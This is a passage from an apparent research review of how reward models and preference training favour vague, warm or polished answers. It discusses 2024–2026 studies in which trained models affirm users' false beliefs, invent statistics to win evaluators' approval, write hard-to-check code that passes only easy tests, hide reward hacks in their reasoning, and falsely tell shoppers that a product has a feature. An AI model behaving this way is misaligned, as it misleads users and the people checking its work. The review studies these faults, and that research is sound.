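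A vague claim, like a hedged one, asserts less and so needs less support. Asserting less is appropriate when the evidence is unclear, but the researchers asked GPT-4o for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" because it touches on many aspects without explaining any, not for honest uncertainty. Arena voters marked down answers with an avoidant tone, so people notice some kinds of evasion, but an answer with eight confidently worded headings does not look evasive.

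The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. In one example, a user asked how researchers had studied systems that ask clarifying questions. Most human raters preferred an answer that named particular models and techniques, while the reward model gave a higher score to a vague answer organized under headings such as "Ongoing Challenges". Only the vague answer was laid out as a list, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness in the test results could be a preference for structure.

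Three of the researchers made the human judgments in this comparison themselves, because the questions were about language-processing research and needed specialist knowledge. They agreed with one another more than the raters did on any other feature, but their judgments are weaker evidence because they knew what the study was about. It would be worth repeating the test with independent doctors and medical questions.

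### Training a reward model against a feature

To correct the reward models, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, adding artificial counterexamples to the training data. They found pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept that answer labelled as the loser. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs, sometimes mixed with ordinary Arena pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

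| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell by about half. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Only the reductions in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance could explain. Training on vagueness, jargon and length together also reduced all three.

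The method worked well where people disliked the feature, but did slightly worse than no intervention where they liked it or were divided. This is because every new pair trains the reward model to prefer the answer without the feature, so it learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. An answer to a cardiologist's technical question may then score lower for using the right terms. Training on pairs labelled as ties, as in *Selective Tie Learning*, would come closer to teaching the model to ignore the feature.

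The test pairs also came from the same rewriting instructions as the training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller for answers that models write vaguely without being told to. The researchers did not use the corrected reward models to train a chat model, and a correction can fail in a different way during that training.

### When a correction moves the problem

A model that can no longer earn points for one feature may start to exploit a related one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The length penalty that made their small model less accurate and more confident also made its confidence less informative. The score for how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect.

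The researchers point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat unhedged answers as confident. To shorten its answer, a model can keep "the tablets are making you ill" and drop "but three people are too few to tell", the clause that showed how weak the argument was.

Length may also be linked to agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that they were. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, perhaps because disagreement takes more explaining. Penalising length could therefore also favour sycophancy, although the researchers found no significant change in how often the model gave way to users in the training experiment.

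A correction can even seem to remove the bias it targets and still fail. The researchers retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across a whole set of test answers, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the new preference was stronger than the old one. Training depends on comparisons within a prompt, so these preferences are the ones that affect what a model learns to write.

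Few developers of corrections have checked for such effects. Of the 30 published works in the researchers' survey, five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers from the resulting models but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of those answers. The researchers recommend using a corrected reward model to train, or choose answers from, at least two different language models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. For laundering, vagueness also belongs on that list, because if a developer removed the credit for courtesy and the model became vaguer, its bad arguments would be less polite but no easier to spot.

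### Reward models in 2026

Newer tests suggest that tone still misleads public reward models when it conflicts with quality. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on Arena votes, selecting pairs where style favored the answer people liked less. The models picked the preferred answer in 32.8% of these pairs on average, with a range from 20.3% to 50.7%. Because the researchers selected the pairs for this conflict, the figures show how far reward models follow style when it misleads them, not how often it does.

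The researchers correct the reward model's scores without retraining it. Their method finds patterns in the model's internal activity that track attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy, then adjusts the final scoring step so that these patterns count for less. For each new set of answers, it chooses which attributes to correct based on how much the scores depend on them. This raised average accuracy on the conflicting pairs to 50.8%, which is a large improvement but only about the level of chance. Two methods that retrained the reward models reached only about 37–38%.

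Liu and colleagues also trained language models on the corrected scores. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge its answers. Training with the original reward model barely raised quality, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, but raised unnecessary verbosity from 0.53 to 0.74. With the corrected reward model, quality rose to 4.53 and verbosity only to 0.58, while sycophancy fell. For a small Llama model, the correction reduced verbosity and sycophancy and left quality about the same. These results are evidence against the idea that reducing verbosity increases sycophancy, or the reverse. However, the main comparison does not cover confidence, the trait that optimization shifted toward in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. The quality scores also come from an AI judge, and AI judges have stylistic biases.

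*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) helps explain why reward models fail on such pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and on a similar dataset called Community Alignment. They ran the training 25 times on each dataset, omitting each pair from five runs, so they could compare how well the models predicted the choice in a pair with and without having trained on it.

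On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple cues, favouring answers that were longer, more complex or compliant with the request. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the reward models usually got it right only if they had memorized the pair from their training data. In PRISM, where 21 different language models wrote the answers, the reward models also learned to favour the style of particular models. They did much worse on unfamiliar pairs when people had preferred the answer from the less favoured model. Such a reward model would tend to underrate a sound argument written in a less favoured style.

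More encouragingly, the reward models had not learned a general rule that favors accepting the user's framing, because on unfamiliar pairs they poorly predicted people's preferences for answers that accepted it without question. All of these findings are associations, and they come from small reward models. The main experiment used models with one billion parameters, and a check with three billion gave similar results.

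Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every answer for 84 features, four of which concerned politeness. In PRISM, the features most closely tied to memorization were the model that wrote the answer, how strongly the user preferred the answer, its complexity, and behaviours such as compliance and refusal. Politeness was not among them. It is therefore an unlikely source of the exceptions that reward models have to memorize, but this finding doesn't show whether reward models score polite answers higher.

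A researcher could test this directly by rewriting answers twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The researcher would write courteous and plain versions of a sound argument about the tablets and of an unsound one, then have reward models score all four. If the courteous versions scored only slightly higher, courtesy would matter mainly when two arguments were about equally good. If the courteous unsound argument beat the plain sound one, training on those scores would favour using courtesy to make bad arguments look sound.

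## Experiments that train models to be warmer and test their accuracy

In two papers from 2026, researchers trained models on friendlier answers and then measured how often the models were wrong. Both papers find that warmer models can become less accurate, but they disagree about whether the warmth is the cause.

### Five models and 1,617 friendlier conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, selected 1,617 conversations from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They balanced the selection across factual questions, creative requests, technical problems, requests for advice, refusals and other conversations. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies to sound as if a close friend had written them. The instructions, printed in the study's preprint, *Training language models to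 be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), told GPT-4o to express empathy, validate the user's feelings, say "we" and use contractions, but keep every fact and add little length. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

Five models then learned to imitate the warm replies through supervised fine-tuning: Llama 8B and Llama 70B from Meta, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B from Alibaba, and GPT-4o itself. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

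The researchers compared each warmer model with its original version on four sets of questions. They used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA (which covers common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked.

Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After allowing for differences between models and tests, it raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 points. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test, so this was an average relative increase of about 60%.

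The paper's abstract and a University of Oxford press statement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, both give a larger figure of 10 to 30 points. Only some combinations of model, test and user message reach that range. In the preprint's tables, which average over the four tests, accuracy on plain questions falls by between 0.25 points for Llama 8B and 15 for Mistral Small.

GPT-4o marked the answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer. A reply that discussed a false theory at length before giving the facts would pass. The error rates therefore leave out some of the answers most relevant to whether models make bad arguments look sound.

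### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, for example by writing "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

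In other versions, the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were about 40% more likely to affirm the false belief. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, the researchers asked every question with and without the false belief. Questions that a model got wrong both times did not add to the difference in error rates between the two versions.

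The researchers suspect that human writing is the cause. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, because contradiction threatens what Brown and Levinson call "face". A model that learns warm phrases from these people may also learn their reluctance to disagree. A second possible explanation is that raters rewarded warmth over correctness and fine-tuning amplifies what the model learned from them. The experiment tests neither explanation.

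### The cold control

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers looked for other causes. Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 8B was the exception, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

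The most important check was a second round of training for Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate. The contrast was greatest with unhappy users. According to the preprint, when a sad user stated a false belief, warm training lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 27.5 points and cold training lowered it by 0.2. Both versions were trained on the same conversations for the same number of passes, so neither the topics nor the amount of training can explain that gap.

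The cold replies may still differ from the warm ones in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by stripping down the warm ones to make them concise and direct, which is also a good way to answer factual questions. Llama 70B was more accurate after cold training than before it. If training on cold replies improves a model's factual answers, comparing warm models with cold ones overstates how much warmth reduces accuracy.

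### The reply: train on the original answers

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study needed a different control. Fine-tuning on long chats might make a model worse at short factual questions whatever the tone, because the two look very different. They call this a distribution shift, and to measure it they trained models on the same kind of conversations with the replies unchanged.

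They rebuilt the dataset with more conversations, 15,870 in all, and made three versions. The "no-tone" version kept the original replies. The warm version used the earlier study's instructions. The "adaptive" version was direct about facts, firm when correcting a mistake, professional on high-stakes subjects, and warm when the user wanted support. They trained three models of about eight billion parameters on each version and ran eleven tests. The table shows the four tests that share sources with the earlier study's tests. Each cell gives scores out of 100 for the original model, the no-tone model, and the warm model, in that order.

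| Test | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| MASK (honesty) | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

Llama lost nine points on TruthfulQA after both warm training and no-tone training. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on TriviaQA after training on the original replies than after training on the warm ones. One of the eleven tests measures empathy, and the warm models naturally did better on it. On the other ten, the warm model scored below the no-tone model in 11 of 30 comparisons, above it in 16 and level with it in 3. If warmth had caused most of the damage, the warm models should have scored clearly lower. The TriviaQA results give some support to the earlier study, since warm Llama and warm Qwen3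 each scored four points below their controls.

According to the reply's abstract, "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is". But in the discussion of these results, the losses are attributed to both the mismatched data and the choice of tone.

### Why the two controls disagree

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control replies | Rewritten to be cold | Left as they were |
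| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Models in the control | Qwen 32B, Llama 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| TruthfulQA and MedQA answers | Free text | Multiple choice |
| Control tested with sad users | Yes | No |

Llama 8B is the only model in both papers, and the results for it conflict less than the titles suggest. In the first study's preprint, warm training lowered its accuracy by only 0.25 points on plain questions, but by 13 points when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues tested their no-tone and warm versions only on plain questions, where the first study had found little effect on this model. They also built a test with sad, angry, happy and desperate messages, but ran it on models trained with a different dataset. On that test, emotional messages lowered the original Llama's TriviaQA score by four points and the warm version's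 by five. This is evidence against warm models being especially vulnerable to emotional messages, at least with that training data.

The second paper also trained its open models more, and at twice the learning rate. If each conversation counts as one training example, they received about 500 updates, compared with about 200 for the open models in the first study. More training on any chat data can make a model lose more of its other skills. This could explain why no-tone training cut Llama's maths score by 14 points in the second study, while the warm models in the first lost almost no maths ability.

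The test format also matters. Before either team trained it, Llama 8B scored 77% on GSM8K in the first study's preprint and 39% in the reply. The first team let it reason step by step, while in a sample question from the reply, the model had to answer with only a number. A number or a multiple-choice letter leaves little room for tone, so such tests could miss an effect that appears in free text. On ten of the eleven tests, the original Llama's scores also match those it got under a prompt that forbade emotional language and pleasantries. If the trained models answered under that prompt too, it may have suppressed some of their warmth, though not all, because the warm models still scored much higher on empathy.

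The no-tone control has its own weakness, because it uses ChatGPT's original replies, whereas the warm replies have gone through a rewriting model that may have tidied them up. The two versions could therefore differ in quality as well as tone, and the original replies might do more damage because they are worse. A better control would have one model rewrite each reply twice, once warmly and once neutrally, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did to make their counterfactual pairs.

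The papers also measure different kinds of sycophancy. The first measures agreement with false factual claims. The second presents a user's opinions on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question and checks whether the model picks the user's side. The original Llama picked the user's side 96% of the time, so warm training had almost no room to increase the rate. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the two kinds are partly separate in Llama. Adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction found for one kind changed that kind much more than the other. In Gemma, however, the two directions were closely aligned.

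### Uniform warmth and honesty

One result in the reply's tables is more consistent with the first study than the reply's title is. Shi and colleagues built a second, smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resemble the tests, covering maths, logic, law, medicine, safety, sycophancy and emotional support. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers that were all warm and another whose tone depended on the subject. Training on either set lowered most scores much less than training on the chat data had, which supports their point about distribution shift.

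Honesty was an exception. MASK tests whether a model will, under pressure, assert something it otherwise says is false. For example, one prompt demands a persuasive article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. The table gives honesty scores out of 100.

| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

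Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and all three did better with the adaptive tone. The test has only 125 prompts, so by a rough calculation a gap of less than about 12 points could be chance. That includes Qwen3's nine-point fall but not Llama's 23-point fall.

This part of the paper lacks a no-tone control, so the drop from the original models may not be due to warmth. Comparing the two trained versions is more informative because both learned from the same questions. But their training differed in more than tone. In the adaptive set, examples about sycophancy had firm answers that corrected the user, which teaches a model to disagree as well as to sound firm. MASK scores also change a lot for reasons other than tone. No-tone training on the chat data raised Qwen3's score from 31 to 63 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 68 to 42.

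Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B with a reward that mainly scored empathy. The model's empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about six points. Of the experiments in the two papers, this one is the closest to RLHF, in which reward models may give flattery higher scores. However, it was a single run with no control for the effect of the training itself.

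### Warmth without training

Prompts offer another way to separate the two explanations, because a distribution shift can't occur without training. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 8B, with no additional training, the first study's instructions to be warm. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 74 with a plain prompt to 58, and its MedQA score fell from 55 to 43. Its maths score rose from 39 to 65, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it organise its reasoning. A prompt to put accuracy before warmth raised its TruthfulQA score to 80, above the plain prompt's 74.

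Ibrahim and colleagues also found that prompting models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects alone than training did. In the preprint, a warm prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by four points on plain questions and by nine when the user stated a false belief, but it raised Llama 70B's accuracy by four points on plain questions.

Results from personality prompts are also mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, ranging from combative critics to accommodating mediators. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed more with users' opinions. But most models agreed with users less when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant, so an agreeable character could still be less sycophantic than the default.

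Training a model to have a broader personality can leave its accuracy mostly intact. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave three small models a "loving" persona. Scores on TruthfulQA barely changed for Llama 8B, rose by about three points for Gemma 4B, and fell by about seven for Qwen2.5 7B. The Qwen model's score fell almost as much with a "flourishing" persona, which focused more on ethics, so the drop may come from something the two personas share, or from the training itself, rather than from affection in particular.

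### What survives both papers

The figure of 7.43 points includes any loss of accuracy caused by fine-tuning on those conversations, so it doesn't measure the effect of warmth alone. The no-tone control shows that this loss can be large in small models. But the reply doesn't rule out an effect of warmth, because its control covers only small models and plain questions, while the first study found its largest effects when users were sad or mistaken.

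The strongest evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is still the gap between warm and cold training in the larger models. The way GPT-4o reworded the replies made a big difference to accuracy, even though it was instructed not to change the facts. Warmth is the obvious candidate, but conciseness and directness could explain part of the gap. The simplest way to settle this would be to train Qwen 32B on the original replies and, separately, on a neutral rewrite, then question both versions as a sad user with a false belief. If accuracy fell by close to 27 points, the data would be the cause, whereas almost no drop would point to warmth.

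Both papers also give developers reason not to apply warmth indiscriminately. Adaptive training improved honesty compared with uniform warmth, and prompts that limited warmth to emotional subjects protected accuracy on factual ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They see OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update as a sign that released systems have the same problem. But all the models in these experiments are much weaker than current ones, and commercial developers may use methods that balance warmth and accuracy better.

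### Wrong answers are not the same as laundering

Both papers count wrong answers and agreement with users. These counts can show that a change in manner comes with a change in content, but they don't measure how persuasive a weak argument becomes or how credible readers find the result.

Some of the warm answers seem to make false claims look credible by giving them a friendly introduction and a show of evidence. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral Small invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history together". It said that there was no definitive proof, but added that the escape "has been supported by several declassified documents". According to the University of Oxford, the original model answered that Hitler killed himself in Berlin. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and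 increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a medical example. Most models say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, but a warm one called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". The researchers did not ask readers whether they believed these answers.

Counting wrong answers can also miss errors in the support for a right one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks which charity began in London in 1961 after an article in *The Observer*. DeepSeek-R1 with adaptive training correctly named Amnesty International, but in a neat numbered list it wrongly stated that the article appeared in November 1960 and concerned prisoners in Northern Ireland. The article came out in May 1961, prompted by the arrest of two students in Portugal. The answer would still get full marks on a test that checks only the charity's name. The warm version gave the right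 name in a short paragraph without those errors, so in this case polish was more of a problem than warmth.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) distinguish a friendly manner from a loss of independent judgement, as Isley and colleagues do. By their standard, a reply with no false statements can still be sycophantic, for example if it favours the user's view by leaving out a relevant alternative. Tests of factual accuracy would not detect this kind of sycophancy.

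Warmth is also a poor proxy for courtesy. The warm replies imitate a close friend, with informal language, reassurance and comments on the user's feelings. The cold ones are brisk, but the instructions for writing them don't call for rudeness. The experiments therefore compare two styles that a moderator on a civil forum would accept, and they don't directly test a model trained only on text without insults. Courtesy might still have a similar effect where it discourages contradiction.

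### An experiment that would test laundering

A direct test would train models on civil and blunt versions of the same arguments. Researchers would start with several thousand short arguments on subjects such as medicine and public policy. Experts would read a plain restatement of each and judge how well its evidence supports its conclusion. A model would then write a courteous version and a blunt one, keeping the claims, evidence, hedges and length the same. The courteous version of the tablets argument, for example, would go into one training set and the blunt version into another. Reviewers would discard any pair whose content differed, so that both sets contained the same mixture of sound and unsound arguments. A third set in plain wording would show whether courtesy or bluntness had caused any difference.

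The researchers would train copies of one model on each set several times, because results can vary between runs. They should start from a model that has only been pretrained, because chat models have already learned to be polite. Each trained model would get new conclusions to argue for and a fixed list of evidence that is sometimes too weak to support them. It would also answer open questions on the same subjects, where it could decline to make the bad argument or point out that the evidence is weak.

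Two groups would rate the arguments without knowing which model had written them. Experts would again judge the support from plain restatements, and ordinary readers would judge it on the same scale from the arguments as written. No reader should see two versions of the same argument. Shi and colleagues took this precaution when they asked people to rate empathy. The ratings below, out of 7, are invented.

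| Training set | Experts' rating of support | Readers' rating of support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Blunt | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Here readers overrate the support in every case, but by 0.6 points more when the model was trained on civil text than on plain text. That extra 0.6 would be the laundering. If the experts' rating for the civil model had also risen by 0.6, the model would have learned to argue better instead.

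To find out how the model did it, the researchers could put every argument into the same neutral wording and show it to new readers. If the extra 0.6 disappeared, the courteous phrasing was responsible. If it remained, the model must have learned something else, such as leaving out inconvenient evidence.

People would have to rate the arguments. When Shi and colleagues compared replies with similar content and length, their best automatic judge matched people's choice of the more empathetic reply only 61% of the time. How convincing an argument seems is unlikely to be easier to judge automatically.

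The same design could imitate moderation with a fourth training set that follows the rule of the forgiving moderator in the forum example. Every unsound argument in it would be courteous, but only some of the sound ones would be. The researchers could then check whether a model trained on this set became more courteous when its evidence was weak.

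## Experiments on whether preference training makes faults harder to see

Developers can catch ordinary mistakes by checking a model's answers, so it would be worse if training on people's preferences made mistakes harder to catch. Researchers have looked for this by comparing models with and without such training, and they describe three problems. Training can hide a fault from someone checking the answer. A model that makes the tablets argument, for example, might stop mentioning that its evidence is three neighbours. Training can also make the answer more polite without fixing the fault, so the model might drop the insult but still tell the reader to stop taking the tablets. Finally, training can make a faulty answer more persuasive. The model might, for instance, add an invented survey to support its advice.

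### Wrong answers that more people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. They used two tasks with known right answers, so they could tell when people wrongly believed the model. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short Python program to solve a puzzle.

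For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B with two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B. People in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest of the puzzle's tests, which averaged 34 per puzzle.

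The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had written an answer. The table shows how approval rose and how often evaluators made mistakes. The last column covers questions that both versions got wrong.

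| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. With the first reward, readers' verdicts became less accurate than random guessing. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The effect was also widespread, as between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work.

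These figures come closer to measuring laundering than a count of wrong answers does, because the answers were no better, yet more people believed them. But Wen and colleagues did not hold the content fixed and vary the tone, so finding out what persuaded people requires examining the answers themselves.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Before RLHF, a bad argument in the reading task was often easy to spot. It might set out to defend one answer but support the other, or cite a passage unrelated to its conclusion. After RLHF, the model argued consistently for its answer. It picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support it, invented more plausible evidence, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. On a question about funding for open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with statistics on economic benefits that, according to Wen and colleagues, it had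 made up. An evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

Little of this is about tone. Statistics and quotations make an answer look careful, as polish does, but an invented figure is a false claim. Wen and colleagues report nothing about courtesy, so their reading experiment supports the suspicion about politeness less well than it supports the broader worry that preference training can make faulty answers more persuasive.

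In the programming task, training mainly made faults harder to find. One program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, yet it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled branches. The student evaluators could find mistakes in a tidy program by reading it, but for a messy one they had to rely on a few tests, which it usually passed. Preference training therefore does not always work by making answers look neater, since neater programs would have helped these evaluators.

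Faults also became harder to see in a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts to a high score) that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faults with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. This type of probe had been almost perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did no better than chance on their own model. One possible reason is that a model that writes a bad program because it can't write a good one has no internal sign of misbehaviour to detect.

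A further experiment suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. The researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

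### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious objection to the reading results. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models had never received the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, a reward model can't determine which answer is right, but it can still give a higher score to an argument that sounds right.

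The model being trained had little more information to work with. The code cut its input to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it found that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, the main way left for it to earn a higher score was to make its answers more convincing.

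They then reran the reading experiment with the Arena reward and gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from giving both models the whole passage.

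Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that common training software often shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentions neither choice, although it presents the training as standard practice.

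The defence is somewhat persuasive for the rater, because people often judge answers about documents they haven't read, and theory predicts that tone and plausibility will count most in this case. It is weaker for the model, because a developer who wants accurate answers would normally let the model read the text it is being asked about. The original reading experiment is best taken as showing what RLHF does when the model can't find the right answer and the rater can't recognise it.

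Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so their result doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers were easy to spot. Suppose people accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues found with the Arena reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. If accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, people would accept a wrong answer on about 24% of questions before training and about 20% after. Readers would be misled slightly less often overall, even though the wrong answers had become much more convincing. A developer would need to measure both accuracy and how often people accept wrong answers to detect both changes.

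The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also agree that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in released systems trained on users' feedback.

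Even without the coding problems, the results would not transfer directly to current systems. Both models had about seven billion parameters and are now several years old, and today's models would get far more of these questions right. The evaluators also had only three minutes, which isn't long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully. With an hour, they might have caught many of the errors, though chatbot users seldom spend that long checking an answer.

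### When the model had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* controlled exactly what information the model received, so the missing-passage objection doesn't apply to it. In the main experiment, an assistant helped a shopper who wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant had private information that showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't indicate either way. The researchers compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

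| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction score. A shopper who is told that the cheapest camera does everything has good reason to be satisfied until they receive it and find that it doesn't.

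To find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew, the researchers compared its claims with its beliefs. They estimated a belief by putting the question in multiple-choice form and recording the probability the model gave to "true". They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

> Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a model gives two statements a 90% chance of being true and two others a 10% chance. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts one likely statement and one unlikely one, and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1. The index thus quantifies Frankfurt's distinction between lying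 and bullshit.

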